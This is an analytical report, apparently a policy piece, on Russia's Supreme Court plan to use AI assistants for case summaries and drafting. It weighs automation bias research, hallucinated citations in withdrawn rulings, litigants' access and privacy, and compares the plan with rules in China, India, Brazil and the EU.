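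If the Supreme Court met its targets, AI would write 30–50% of drafts and judges would approve 80% of those more or less unchanged, so 24–40% of all drafts would enter case files with little or no editing. Many would be harmless, since a procedural document can be a one-paragraph order setting a hearing date. An 80% target is modest for such orders but much riskier for judgments that explain why a judge believed one witness and not another, so the Supreme Court should at least report the two kinds of document separately.

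### Do people defer to machines?

The worry behind these calculations is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Many of the experiments with judges use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. A score is simpler than a summary of evidence, but both raise the question of whether judges keep their own view.

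*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge received a program's scores and bail recommendation. The advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to demand cash bail. Following the program's recommendation in every case would have done worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. This is the most encouraging result for Krasnov's position, because it comes from real cases rather than a laboratory. But it comes from a single county, where the judge could hear both sides and treat the score as one more opinion.

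Hypothetical cases have shown larger effects. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 American judges a description of a defendant, who was poor in some versions and better off in others. Some of the judges also saw a risk assessment. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* reports that seeing the assessment lowered the share who would jail the better-off defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised the share who would jail the poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. The same information moved judges in opposite directions, so they were interpreting it in light of what they already believed about the defendant rather than simply obeying the machine. This is harder to detect than obedience.

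People may also trust a machine no more than they trust a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others received the same prediction from a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* found no greater deference to the algorithm in any of the three. The civil servants in the last experiment may have been unusually wary, because it followed a national scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm had helped to single out innocent families as suspected fraudsters, but the first two experiments had the same result. A Russian judge who trusts an AI assistant as much as a trusted clerk would not show automation bias by this measure, but could still sign a ruling that contains the assistant's mistakes.

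Research on generated text is closer to the Concept's plans. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 American law students complete six legal tasks, some without AI, some with OpenAI's model o1-preview, and some with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it writes. Both tools made the students much faster at most of the tasks. The students left some hallucinations in the work they did with o1-preview, but their work with Vincent AI contained about as few as their work without AI, so retrieval largely solved the problem. Both tools are now old, and students are not judges. Still, the result supports Kunev's choice of official sources more than it supports relying on readers to catch mistakes.

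In these studies, how much people defer to the machine depends on the task, the tool and the person. The experiments aren't enough to predict that Russian judges will accept whatever the assistant produces, but they give even less reason to assume that legal responsibility will make judges catch its mistakes.

### Two rulings withdrawn in the United States

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found serious errors in them. Both judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for an explanation, that a member of their staff had used AI.

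Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His ruling contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it misstated the outcomes of several cases. Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers.

The other ruling contained errors about the evidence. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the case and referred to statements from four people whose declarations were not in the file. A law clerk had drafted it using Perplexity, an AI search service. Checking only the legal citations would not have revealed that the declarations were missing.

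Both judges said the drafts had gone onto the public record before their chambers finished the usual review. Wingate then required a second clerk to check every draft independently, and staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited. These measures are sensible, but they reduce the time that AI saves.

A case from the US state of Georgia is closer to the Concept's target for approved drafts, because a trial judge received a finished draft, found it plausible and signed it. The husband's lawyer in a divorce dispute had prepared the order, which relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* on 30 June 2025 and suggested that AI might have produced the false cases.

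Three rulings can't show how common such errors are among the enormous number that American courts issue each year. Unlike the public chatbots that the federal judges' staff used, the Russian services would run on a closed network and draw on official sources. But the cases do show that a judge's name on a ruling doesn't prove that the judge checked it. In all three, lawyers or a higher court found the errors. Those lawyers had clients with money or rights at stake, and they had professional training that many people who receive an order about a utility debt lack.

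### How long does a full check take?

Elena Galyashina, a professor at the Kutafin Moscow State Law University, is more confident. According to Vesti's *Профессор МГЮА оценила концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026), she said the Concept takes account of the fears citizens and judges may have and will keep the risks to a minimum. She considers removing routine work the most important part of the plan. The court has thought about hallucinations, but each of its safeguards has a weak point.

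AI tools make things up less often when they draw on official sources, but they still do it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real legal documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated in 17–33% of cases, under a broad definition that included citing a real source for something it did not support. The tests date from 2024 and today's models are much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to the Russian services. But a register of genuine rulings still can't reveal when an AI tool has cited a real ruling for something it doesn't support.

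In principle, Kunev's rule for drafts covers that gap because, РАПСИ reported, it requires judges to check every legal reference and every fact. A careful judge following it would catch nearly all fabrications, including Wingate's missing witnesses.

A justice of the peace has about twenty minutes for an entire case, which leaves little time to check a machine's draft. If a short draft contains 15 statements of fact and 5 legal references, and each fact takes one minute to check and each reference three, the check takes half an hour. Even if software opened the right page at once and halved the work, the check would take up three quarters of the twenty minutes. The judge would still have to look for anything the draft left out.

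The rule will probably work in a complicated commercial dispute, where a judge may spend days on the file and half an hour of checking adds little. In high-volume cases, judges are likely to check a few statements and trust the rest. The court could plan for this by deciding which facts a judge must always verify, such as the sum, the dates that determine a penalty and whether the defendant received notice of the case. Judges would have time to check a short compulsory list, so it would protect people better than a requirement to check everything.

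The risk matrix, which Российская газета mentioned in its account of the Concept, could record such choices. A risk matrix lists dangers, rates each for likelihood and harm, and assigns a countermeasure. The accuracy of the ratings depends on the quality of the tests behind them. An invented ruling, an omitted receipt and a judge who doesn't read the draft need separate entries, because a database of official decisions helps only with the invented ruling.

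### Teaching judges to disagree

Krasnov accepts that judges' own skills are part of the problem. He told Коммерсантъ in October that the judge of the future must have "the professional ability to disagree with artificial intelligence" and to give reasons for disagreeing. Российская газета reported that he wants training in digital skills tailored to different kinds of proceedings. This is sensible, since a judge in a bankruptcy case and a judge who decides on detention have to watch for different mistakes.

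Judges at the Lebedev university are already training on cases that include video created or altered with AI. They have to identify what needs checking and write questions for an expert, according to Коммерсантъ. They also practise finding errors in legal positions that an AI system proposes. These exercises are much more useful than a lecture on how neural networks work, because the judge has to find something wrong. The descriptions of the training don't mention an exercise in which a summary of the file is accurate but leaves out an important document, which would better prepare judges for a tool that analyses evidence.

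The October session at Sberbank's corporate university also served as training. Supreme Court judges and the heads of lower courts heard from the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, and its experts described the use of AI agents in public administration. Court staff then tried AI products on work tasks, the Supreme Court reported on its website. Krasnov told the participants that a judge can no longer be an active arbiter without a professional command of digital tools. Trying the products is a good way to learn what they can do, but a company that develops AI has little reason to choose examples in which its products fail.

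Knowing about AI may not be enough to resist its errors. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The doctors were under time pressure, as judges are. Their training did not stop the errors from lowering their scores, though it may have reduced the effect, since the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

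Warnings have a mixed record too. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to see risk scores only with a written list of the scores' limitations. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this remedy on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged 50 real cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. A stronger version, with graphic warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, did make participants follow the advice less, but they departed from it more often when it was closer to the truth.

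To catch the machine's mistakes, a judge needs an independent view to compare with its output, and software can require one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. A similar rule for judges might require them to open the main documents and note the disputed facts before the summary appears. This would take up some of the time the assistant is supposed to save, and would probably make judges less enthusiastic about using it.

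The court could test whether such a rule is worthwhile by planting errors in training copies of closed cases, where they would not harm real borrowers. It could remove the receipt from a loan summary or change one date in a chronology, then count how many judges notice. Half the judges could see the summary at once and the other half only after noting the disputed facts. The test would also measure the share of faulty drafts that judges catch, which the 80% target does not include.

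## What can the parties see, challenge and keep private?

If the borrower in the loan dispute were shown the summary, he would notice at once that it omits his receipt for 400,000 roubles, because he filed it himself. Parties usually know their case better than the judge does, and each has a strong motive to find the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a judge notices half of an assistant's serious omissions, and the party harmed by an omission would notice 80% of them if shown the summary. If the judge and the party notice omissions independently, showing the party the summary reduces the share that nobody notices from 50% to 10% (0.5 × 0.2).

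In РАПСИ's account of his Kazan talk, Kunev did not describe a check of this kind or say who would read the log. Press accounts of the Concept don't mention any duty to tell the parties that an assistant has processed their case, show them its summary or let them correct it. If there were such a duty, officials would probably have publicised it, because it would answer an obvious objection to the plan.

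Galyashina, the professor who welcomed the Concept, told Vesti that the assistant's work has to be transparent, with procedures that people can understand. But that work won't be transparent to the borrower if only court administrators can read the log.

### The case file and the judge's notes

Article 35 of the Civil Procedure Code lets parties read and copy the case materials, so the borrower can read the summary if the court puts it in the file. If the summary counts as the judge's working notes, he probably can't, just as he can't demand the notes a clerk wrote for the judge. The opening provisions of the November order on digital transformation don't specify whether an assistant's output is case material or working notes.

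Judges have a good reason to keep some of their exchanges with the program private. Russian judges decide cases in a deliberation room that nobody else may enter, and the law protects the secrecy of their deliberations. A log might show that the judge first asked for reasons to accept the receipt and then for reasons to reject it. Publishing those questions would expose the judge's doubts and give the losing side material to attack the ruling, and judges would soon stop asking such questions.

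This argument doesn't apply to a summary or list of contradictions that the program produced before the hearing, when the judge had nothing to deliberate on yet. The court could give those to both sides and keep the judge's later questions secret. Both sides would complain about what the summary left out, and some complaints would be tactical, but a judge can check the page a complaint refers to and dismiss the complaint if it is unfounded.

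Courts already have a model for such corrections in Article 231 of the same code, which gives the parties five days after the hearing record is signed to point out mistakes and gaps. They can compare the record with the audio. If a program attributes the engineer's admission to the wrong witness, the contractor can have it corrected. Transcription is the only use of AI in the trials where the parties already have a procedure for challenging the result.

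Applicants will also see the filing assistant's prompts in real time, according to РАПСИ. Parties have more at stake with the judge's assistant, but so far they can see less of it.

Russian scholars disagree about whether the codes need changing. Drozd saw little need for new legislation if AI works like a clerk, whereas Zagotovkin and Rylsky (2025), in *Проблемы интеграции искусственного интеллекта в судебную систему Российской Федерации*, set out to find conflicts between AI and Russian procedural law and to recommend changes. Tkacheva proposes requiring judges in criminal cases to explain why they disagree with the AI's output. Under this rule, defendants would learn that AI was used only when the judge rejected its output, although they most need to know when the judge accepts it.

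The judge could quickly add one sentence to the ruling: "The court used an AI assistant to summarise the case materials." The borrower would then know to compare the ruling with the file, though the sentence wouldn't show him what went wrong.

### What an appeal could rest on

The borrower can appeal over the overlooked receipt without knowing about the assistant. Article 330 of the Civil Procedure Code lets a higher court overturn a ruling that gets the relevant facts wrong or draws conclusions that don't fit them, whether a program or a judge caused the error.

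This works only if the ruling contains reasons. In the minor cases that justices of the peace hear, the justice may give only the outcome unless a party asks for the reasons within a short deadline. Someone who misses the deadline may never learn that a document was overlooked. A debtor ordered to pay a small debt has a much simpler remedy. If the debtor objects within ten days of receiving the order, the justice must cancel it. Because the debtor doesn't have to prove any error, human or machine, this is the best protection in the system against a faulty draft, provided the order reaches the debtor.

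It is harder to appeal on the ground that the judge never examined the evidence. The hearing record normally lists the documents that the judge went through. If the receipt is on the list, a higher court will usually assume that the judge read it, even if the judge saw only a summary. If the audio of the hearing shows that the court went through 600 pages in four minutes, the borrower has a serious argument, although the judge may have read the file the evening before.

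Third, an appellant could challenge the use of AI itself. Article 330 also forbids overturning a correct ruling for purely formal reasons, so one who proves only that the judge used an assistant will probably lose. The appellant would have to show that the assistant affected the result, which is difficult without the summary or the log.

A higher court must overturn a ruling if the secrecy of deliberations was breached, even if the outcome was right. If a judge typed a tentative decision into a public chatbot, a lawyer could argue that the judge had disclosed it to the company that runs the chatbot. The official assistant's closed network makes that argument much weaker, unless administrators can read the log before the judge has signed the ruling.

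The Supreme Court announced a nationwide review of cases involving AI in May, intending to find out how often such disputes arise. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that the review would include government decisions based on AI recommendations. Its topics also include appeals on the ground that the judge used AI to reach the decision, according to *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*, a note by the Russian law firm KKMP. Neither account names a ruling on such an appeal. In June, Dmitry Efimov, a deputy head of department at the court, called Russian practice on AI fragmentary, according to Парламентская газета's *В Верховном суде рассказали о делах, где использовался ИИ* (2026). He said the review would show how many cases there had been and which conflicts in the law the court needed to explain.

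Such an explanation would bind every lower court in practice, so it could be a faster way than legislation to give the parties a right to see the summary. But the Supreme Court would be deciding when the use of AI makes a ruling unsafe while also aiming for more than 95% of judges to use it. A broad right of appeal would make that target harder to reach.

### Who pays for a mistake?

If the borrower discovers the omission too late to appeal and has already paid the extra 400,000 roubles, Kunev's assurance that the judge bears full responsibility won't get him the money back. Under Article 1070 of the Civil Code, the state compensates people for a wrong decision in a civil case only if a criminal conviction has established the judge's guilt, and a judge who trusted a plausible summary has almost certainly committed no crime.

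The borrower could try to sue the company that supplied the model, but he has no contract with it and would have to prove that its software caused the loss. The company would answer that a judge made the decision. KKMP notes that the Supreme Court's review will focus particularly on compensation for harm caused by AI decisions and on choosing the right defendant. This covers AI in general, from banks to hospitals, but these questions are hardest for the courts' own assistants, because the law protects judges from such claims to keep them independent.

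Lawyers who welcome the Concept mostly point to benefits earlier in a case. Galyashina said that everyone who goes to court knows how much time they spend in the registry, the office that accepts documents and issues copies. Nekrasova, writing for Garant, considers the Concept long overdue because courts are short of staff and constantly overloaded with cases and documents.

A faster registry would help the parties. If a court returns a claim because a document is missing, the limitation period, usually three years, generally continues to run as if the claim had never been filed. A prompt that catches the missing document could therefore save the claim. It also carries little risk, since the applicant sees the prompt and can correct it. Support for this part of the plan is therefore a weak argument for summaries that only the judge sees.

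Некрасова also mentions assigning cases to judges when she asks how far AI should go. This matters to litigants because the choice of judge can decide a close case. The Civil Procedure Code already provides for an automated system that takes account of judges' workload and specialisation. A party can check a simple rule of that kind, at least in principle, but could hardly check a model that had learned from past rulings which judge tends to decide quickly or to favour a particular side.

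### What the files contain

The Moscow radio station Business FM asked lawyers about the Concept on the day the press reported it. According to the headline of its report, *Правовые эксперты* (2026), they think AI is a good helper in court work but personal data is an important issue.

A loan file may contain passport details, addresses, bank statements and proof of income. A divorce file may also contain medical records, private messages and a psychologist's report on a child. Much of this information is about people who did not choose to go to court, such as a friend named on a bank transfer.

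Russia's main rules on personal data are in Federal Law No. 152-ФЗ of 2006. It allows courts to process data in connection with legal proceedings without a person's consent, and makes a similar exception for health data and other sensitive information when courts need it to administer justice. The borrower therefore can't keep his bank statement away from an assistant by refusing consent. Article 16 is unlikely to help him either. It generally prohibits decisions with legal consequences if they rest *solely* on automated processing, but a judge's signature is probably enough to take a ruling outside that prohibition, even if the judge looked at the draft only briefly.

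The law does require any processing of the data to be compatible with the purpose for which the operator collected it. Using an assistant to summarise the borrower's file leaves the model unchanged and helps decide his case, which is why he and the lender supplied the documents. Training changes the model for use in other people's cases, and it is much harder to argue that the borrower's bank statement was collected for that.

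Language models memorise some of their training text. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. If a court trained a model on divorce files, deleting the files afterwards would not remove what the model had memorised.

The court's announced training material largely avoids this privacy risk, because the Supreme Court's legal positions are public and courts of general jurisdiction remove most personal details from rulings before putting them online. The risk would increase if developers later trained the assistant on the real files it had summarised or on judges' corrections to its drafts. Developers will be strongly tempted to do so, since these would be the most useful training data the court has. The Supreme Court could prohibit this, or allow it only after staff had removed names and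 other identifying details. Removing names isn't always enough, because people in a small town may recognise someone from the facts of a case, such as the loss of a hand at the local sawmill.

The closed network protects files from outsiders but not from curious court employees. Today, an employee who wants to read about a neighbour's divorce has to know where to look, but a good search tool over a unified system could find the file from a vague description. The log should deter this because it records who made each query. But it would also contain fragments of confidential files, so the court needs to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

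The parties can also expose each other's private information. Kunev's ban on sending data to public clouds applies to court services, not to the lender's lawyer. The lawyer receives copies of the borrower's documents and may paste them into a public chatbot to draft a reply, and the borrower would probably never find out.

### Chatbots on the parties' side

Некрасова reports that litigants have long been actively using chatbots to prepare their legal positions. On 9 September, six days after Krasnov approved the Concept, the business newspaper Ведомости (2026) reported in *Верховный суд рекомендовал адвокатам проверять документы после использования ИИ* that the Supreme Court had advised lawyers to check their documents after using AI. The Court did so because one side's representative had cited an AI-generated explanation attributed to a court.

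Ведомости describes the response as a recommendation. That is mild, but a false citation in a party's document does less damage than one in a ruling, because the judge is supposed to know the law and can look up the citation, and the opponent has a strong incentive to check it too. If the court can't find the source, it should disregard the citation and decide the claim on the actual law, since a client with a good case shouldn't lose it because of a careless lawyer. If the false citation wasted time, it would be fairer to make the party who filed it pay the extra costs. Commercial courts can already do this when a party abuses its procedural rights.

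Some parties go further and offer a chatbot's answer as evidence. Suppose the lender photographs the receipt, asks a chatbot whether the signature is his, and files the printout when it answers no. The printout proves only that the chatbot gave this answer. The lender could get the opposite answer by rewording his question, and he would file only the one that helped his case. The court would still need a handwriting expert, who is criminally liable for a knowingly false opinion.

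A chatbot's output can still be good evidence when the dispute is about the output itself. For example, a copy of a customer's conversation with a shop's chatbot shows whether it offered a refund. It is harder to deal with an expert who signs an opinion written by a chatbot, because the document looks like any other expert opinion. According to KKMP, the Supreme Court's review is also due to cover how courts treat AI-generated documents and expert opinions.

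Efimov described a drug case in which the accused denied acting in an organised group, which brings a much heavier sentence, on the grounds that AI could have replaced the other members. The argument has some merit, because a courier who receives every instruction by text message may have no way of knowing whether a person sent it. But a court would want some evidence that software was actually sending the messages, beyond the fact that it could have.

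Krasnov told court staff at Sberbank's corporate university that people also use AI to abuse their legal rights, the Supreme Court reported. One way could be to flood the court with text. A chatbot can turn a two-page complaint about cold radiators into forty pages in a minute, and an overworked justice will then want an assistant to summarise it. If the summary leaves out the important sentence, a justice who hasn't read the full complaint will miss it.

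The lender's chatbot printout goes into the case file, so the borrower can read it, ask how the lender worded the question and submit a different answer from the same chatbot. He can't do any of this with the court's own summary unless the court shows it to him.

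## How do China, India, Brazil and the European Union draw the line?

None of the four jurisdictions bans AI from court work, but their rules differ on what a program may do with evidence, what the parties are told about it and who checks the courts. From December 2027, a court in the European Union that used an AI assistant to analyse evidence would have to tell the borrower, while in Brazil the judge could choose whether to mention it.

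China's Supreme People's Court issued its rules to all courts in December 2022 as a set of opinions. In India, the High Court of Kerala, a southern state, adopted a policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Brazil's National Council of Justice, the constitutional body that oversees how courts are run, issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software, including software for courts, as a product and leaves the rules of evidence mostly to national law.

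| | Analysis of evidence | Drafting | Disclosure to the parties | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Planned, including the search for contradictions | 30–50% of procedural documents by 2030 | No known duty | The Supreme Court and its own Centre |
| China | Allowed, as a reference for the judge | Allowed, as a reference for the judge | Labels on the product, no notice in the case | The Supreme People's Court |
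| India (Kerala) | Assistance only, no findings | AI may not arrive at an order or judgment | No notice, but the court keeps a record | The High Court, over the district courts |
| Brazil | High-risk if the tool weighs evidence | Low-risk if the judge gives the instructions | At the judge's discretion | The National Council of Justice |
| EU, from December 2027 | High-risk, with exceptions | High-risk if the tool applies law to facts | Notice to individuals | Authorities outside the courts |

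### Extracting facts and weighing proof

Brazil comes closest to putting Krasnov's distinction between analysis and assessment into a binding rule. An annex to Resolution 615 sorts AI tools by risk. A tool that extracts information from documents to classify and group it is low-risk, and so is one that transcribes hearings, provided a person checks the result. A tool that assesses whether documents, testimony or expert opinions are suitable as evidence, and how much they should count, is high-risk.

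Brazil lets courts use high-risk tools if they assess the tools' likely effects, audit them regularly and monitor them continuously. Brazil therefore lets software help with work that Krasnov said belongs to humans, under conditions that someone can check. Krasnov promised a stricter limit, but without comparable conditions to support it.

The resolution bans courts from using AI to rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality in order to judge how plausible their testimony is. But a tool whose summary left out the receipt for 400,000 roubles might still be classed as low-risk, because it would officially only be extracting information.

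The EU's high-risk class begins earlier. Under Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024), it includes systems meant to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law, or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. Russian officials' main assurance is that a human makes the final decision, whereas in the EU human oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk tools.

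The preamble to the act excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from rulings. The European Commission gives the example of a program that assigns cases according to judges' specialisation, workload and holidays. It adds that the program might not be excluded if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction or whether a case needed a panel of judges.

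Under a broader exception in Article 6, a tool in one of the listed areas isn't classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions and only does a limited job, such as preparing material for a human assessment. The preamble gives software that indexes and searches files as an example of such preparation.

The Russian argument about analysis and assessment therefore also comes up in Europe. A supplier could claim that a list of contradictions only prepares the judge's work. That argument is convincing for a searchable index but not for a summary. The supplier classifies its own product first, but it must document its reasons, and an authority can later disagree. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with such cases, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice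 can give a final interpretation of the act.

China's opinions openly accept AI analysis of evidence. They list "evidence guidance and review" among the uses that courts should support, along with finding similar cases and helping to write documents. AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results may serve only as a reference. This is very close to the Concept, which also lets software work on evidence and leaves the decision to a human.

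Chinese courts had such tools before the opinions. In Shanghai, police, prosecutors and judges share a criminal-case system called 206, which developers began building in 2017. It checks individual pieces of evidence against standards for each type of crime, and looks for gaps and contradictions in the evidence as a whole. A shared checklist can stop a weak case before it reaches court. But the police, the prosecutor and the judge may all overlook a kind of doubt that the checklist omits.

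Kerala's policy has the strictest wording. It forbids using AI to arrive at any findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. In Indian legal usage, a finding is the court's conclusion on a disputed question, such as whether the lender signed the receipt. The policy would leave that question to the judge, as Krasnov promised to do. But a program that left the receipt out of a summary would not have made a finding, so the ban might not apply.

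Kerala's policy covers only that state. India's Supreme Court has had its own AI research assistant, SUPACE, since 2021. It is meant to extract facts from case files for judges, and the government still described it as experimental in 2025. In November 2025, the court's research centre published a white paper on AI in the judiciary that recommends secure in-house systems, ethics committees and records of use. Its recommendations are not binding, so district judges outside Kerala can disregard them without breaking a rule.

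### Who proposes the outcome of a draft?

Russian officials haven't said whether the judge or the program will propose the outcome when AI drafts a ruling. In Brazil, a program's risk class largely depends on this. A program that produces supporting text is low-risk if the judge supervises it, writes the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits of the case. A program that draws its own conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk.

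In the boiler case, a Brazilian judge could decide to cut the penalty to 20,000 roubles and have a low-risk tool write up the reasons. If the tool proposed the amount, it would be high-risk. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the ruling looks the same in both cases. An auditor would need to see the judge's instructions to tell them apart.

The EU draws a similar line. Drafting the reasons for a ruling usually means applying the law to facts, so a tool that does this is likely to be high-risk. Article 6 makes an exception for software that improves work a human has already completed, and the standard example is polishing the language of a judge's own text.

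Chinese courts have gone further in practice. In 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen began using an AI system that covers 85 steps of court work, from registering a case and reading the file to drafting the ruling. The 2022 opinions give every user the right to decline the software's help and stop using it at any time. Russia has announced no such right, and its target of more than 95% regular use makes one less likely.

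A Chinese judge's freedom to refuse may be narrower than it sounds. The same opinions provide for automatic warnings when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases, and they list these warnings under court management rather than help for judges. Russian judges have more reason to fear this use of a consistency checker than any other.

Brazil treats tools that detect deviations as low-risk, provided they don't replace human evaluation. The EU also exempts some such tools, but the exemption concerns decisions that a human has already made. The Russian checker would fit that exemption poorly, because a warning that reaches a judge before the ruling is final can change the outcome.

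Kerala restricts AI in drafting the most, though its courts use AI for other work. Since November 2025, its district courts have had to record witness testimony with a transcription program called Adalat AI. Kerala's AI policy requires translators or judges to check machine translations, which matters because witnesses there usually speak Malayalam and many court documents are in English.

### What the parties find out

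The AI Act gives individuals two rights that no one has announced for Russian litigants. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by such a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

Neither right guarantees a copy of the summary. The borrower would learn that the court had used an assistant and roughly what it did, and he could then ask whether the assistant had taken account of his receipt. The contractor in the boiler case would probably have neither right, because both belong to natural persons and the contractor is likely to be a company.

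In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may mention this in the text but doesn't have to. The court's internal system, however, must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The court can therefore investigate a faulty tool, but a party who suspects a mistake has to persuade someone else to look at the record.

Kerala's courts must record every use of AI, including which tool they used and how a human checked the result. Kunev's log for Russia would show the exchange between the program and its user. The Kerala record must also describe the checking, so an inspector could discover that a judge had checked citations but never opened the evidence. However, the record is kept for the court and does not serve as notice to the parties.

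China's opinions require suppliers and courts to explain, in terms that users understand, what an AI product can do, how well it works and what its limits are. A litigant could learn from these explanations that summaries sometimes omit documents, but not whether a judge had read such a summary in their own case.

### Who checks the courts?

The EU's AI Act requires member countries to have their data protection authorities, or other bodies with comparable independence, supervise AI tools used in courts. These authorities can demand a supplier's documents and test its software, but they may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. For example, an inspector could establish that a tool misses four contradictions in ten, but couldn't tell a judge which witness to believe. This limit addresses a likely Russian objection that outside supervision of court software would threaten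 judges' independence.

The inspectors could also check whether the supplier of a high-risk system had met its duties under the act. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy and how it measured that accuracy, design the system to keep logs, and enable users to guard against automation bias, which the act mentions by name. The Concept's target of more than 90% accuracy would not be enough without a definition of accuracy.

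These rules do not yet protect litigants in Europe. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards suppliers need. The first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, came out only in October 2026.

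The Commission was also late, presenting its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after they were due, with no formal timetable for adopting them (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only gained time. If suppliers can't meet the requirements, courts may end up with fewer tools rather than safer ones. Russia, however, plans to give every court its AI services by mid-2027, some months before the European rules apply, and has no comparable rules of its own in prospect.

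Brazil's supervision already works, though it comes partly from within the judiciary. The National Council of Justice supervises the courts' AI tools. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the president of the Supreme Federal Court chairs it. The others are two prosecutors, two lawyers nominated by the bar and two citizens chosen by Congress. Under Resolution 615, the council is helped by a national AI committee that includes representatives of the bar.

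In November 2023, before the resolution, the council opened an inquiry into Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, over a ruling that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. Rodrigues blamed a staff member's mistake and a heavy workload. The losing side's lawyer had noticed the false precedents, much as lawyers did in the American cases.

In Kerala, the High Court supervises the district courts and can discipline judges and staff who break the AI policy. The policy also covers their use of AI on their own phones. They should avoid cloud services that the High Court hasn't approved, and they must report errors in approved tools. The High Court is at least separate from the courts that use the tools, but it approves the tools itself, so a report of a serious error also calls its own decision into question.

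China's system has the same weakness as Russia's, because the Supreme People's Court promotes the use of AI, sets the rules and enforces them mainly through checks within the courts, such as ethics reviews and security assessments. Of the four, China is therefore closest to Russia in how it supervises the tools as well as in what it lets them do. Russia could learn more easily from Brazil than from the EU, because it could copy Brazil's risk classes without first creating an independent regulator.

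### Krasnov's proposals to the BRICS courts

In New Delhi, Krasnov proposed a permanent working group on AI for the BRICS supreme courts. The courts would use it to regularly share court practice, methods and risk assessments, according to a news item from Russia's Supreme Court. He also wanted common ethical principles, regular exchanges and training for judges and court staff, and a shared approach to what he called the digital sovereignty of courts. He said the exchanges should start at once, without waiting for formal approval.

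The ethical principles would form a framework document with three common values: judges' independence, the parties' right to know the grounds for a decision, and the rule against delegating the final judgement to an algorithm. China, Brazil and Kerala already reserve the decision for a judge, so they could accept the third without changing much. The right to know the grounds would not guarantee transparency about AI, because a ruling can give full reasons without mentioning the assistant that supplied them. A duty to disclose the assistant's use would go further, and some of the courts might well refuse it.

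The working group is probably the most useful proposal. Courts that have tried similar tools could tell each other what went wrong, which would most help courts with little money for testing. But if each court shared only demonstrations and figures for hours saved, the group would mostly help suppliers.

Reports of the forum don't show the other courts adopting Krasnov's proposals. IANS's *CJI Surya Kant calls for healthy disagreement, deliberation* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the day he spoke, lists AI in the judiciary as one of four themes. It summarises his speech as being about cooperation and a multipolar world, and doesn't mention the working group. Two other heads of courts made remarks that fit his proposals but didn't respond to them. Mohammed Hamad Al Badi Al Dhaheri, of the Supreme Court of the United Arab Emirates, said AI should not remove the human element from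 justice. Indonesia's chief justice, Sunarto, called for exchanging best practice and for a durable platform for dialogue.

India's chief justice, Surya Kant, who was the host, compared BRICS to Nalanda, an ancient Indian university that never required scholars to agree on a common system of law before it admitted them. He praised it as "a healthy and hospitable space for disagreement and deliberation". Kant may not have been thinking of AI, but his remarks give little reason to expect India to sign common principles quickly. According to The Pioneer's *CJI pushes BRICS to build stronger justice ties* (2026), his own proposal was a common platform for arbitration and mediation in commercial disputes, and AI was among the subjects he discussed with individual delegations.

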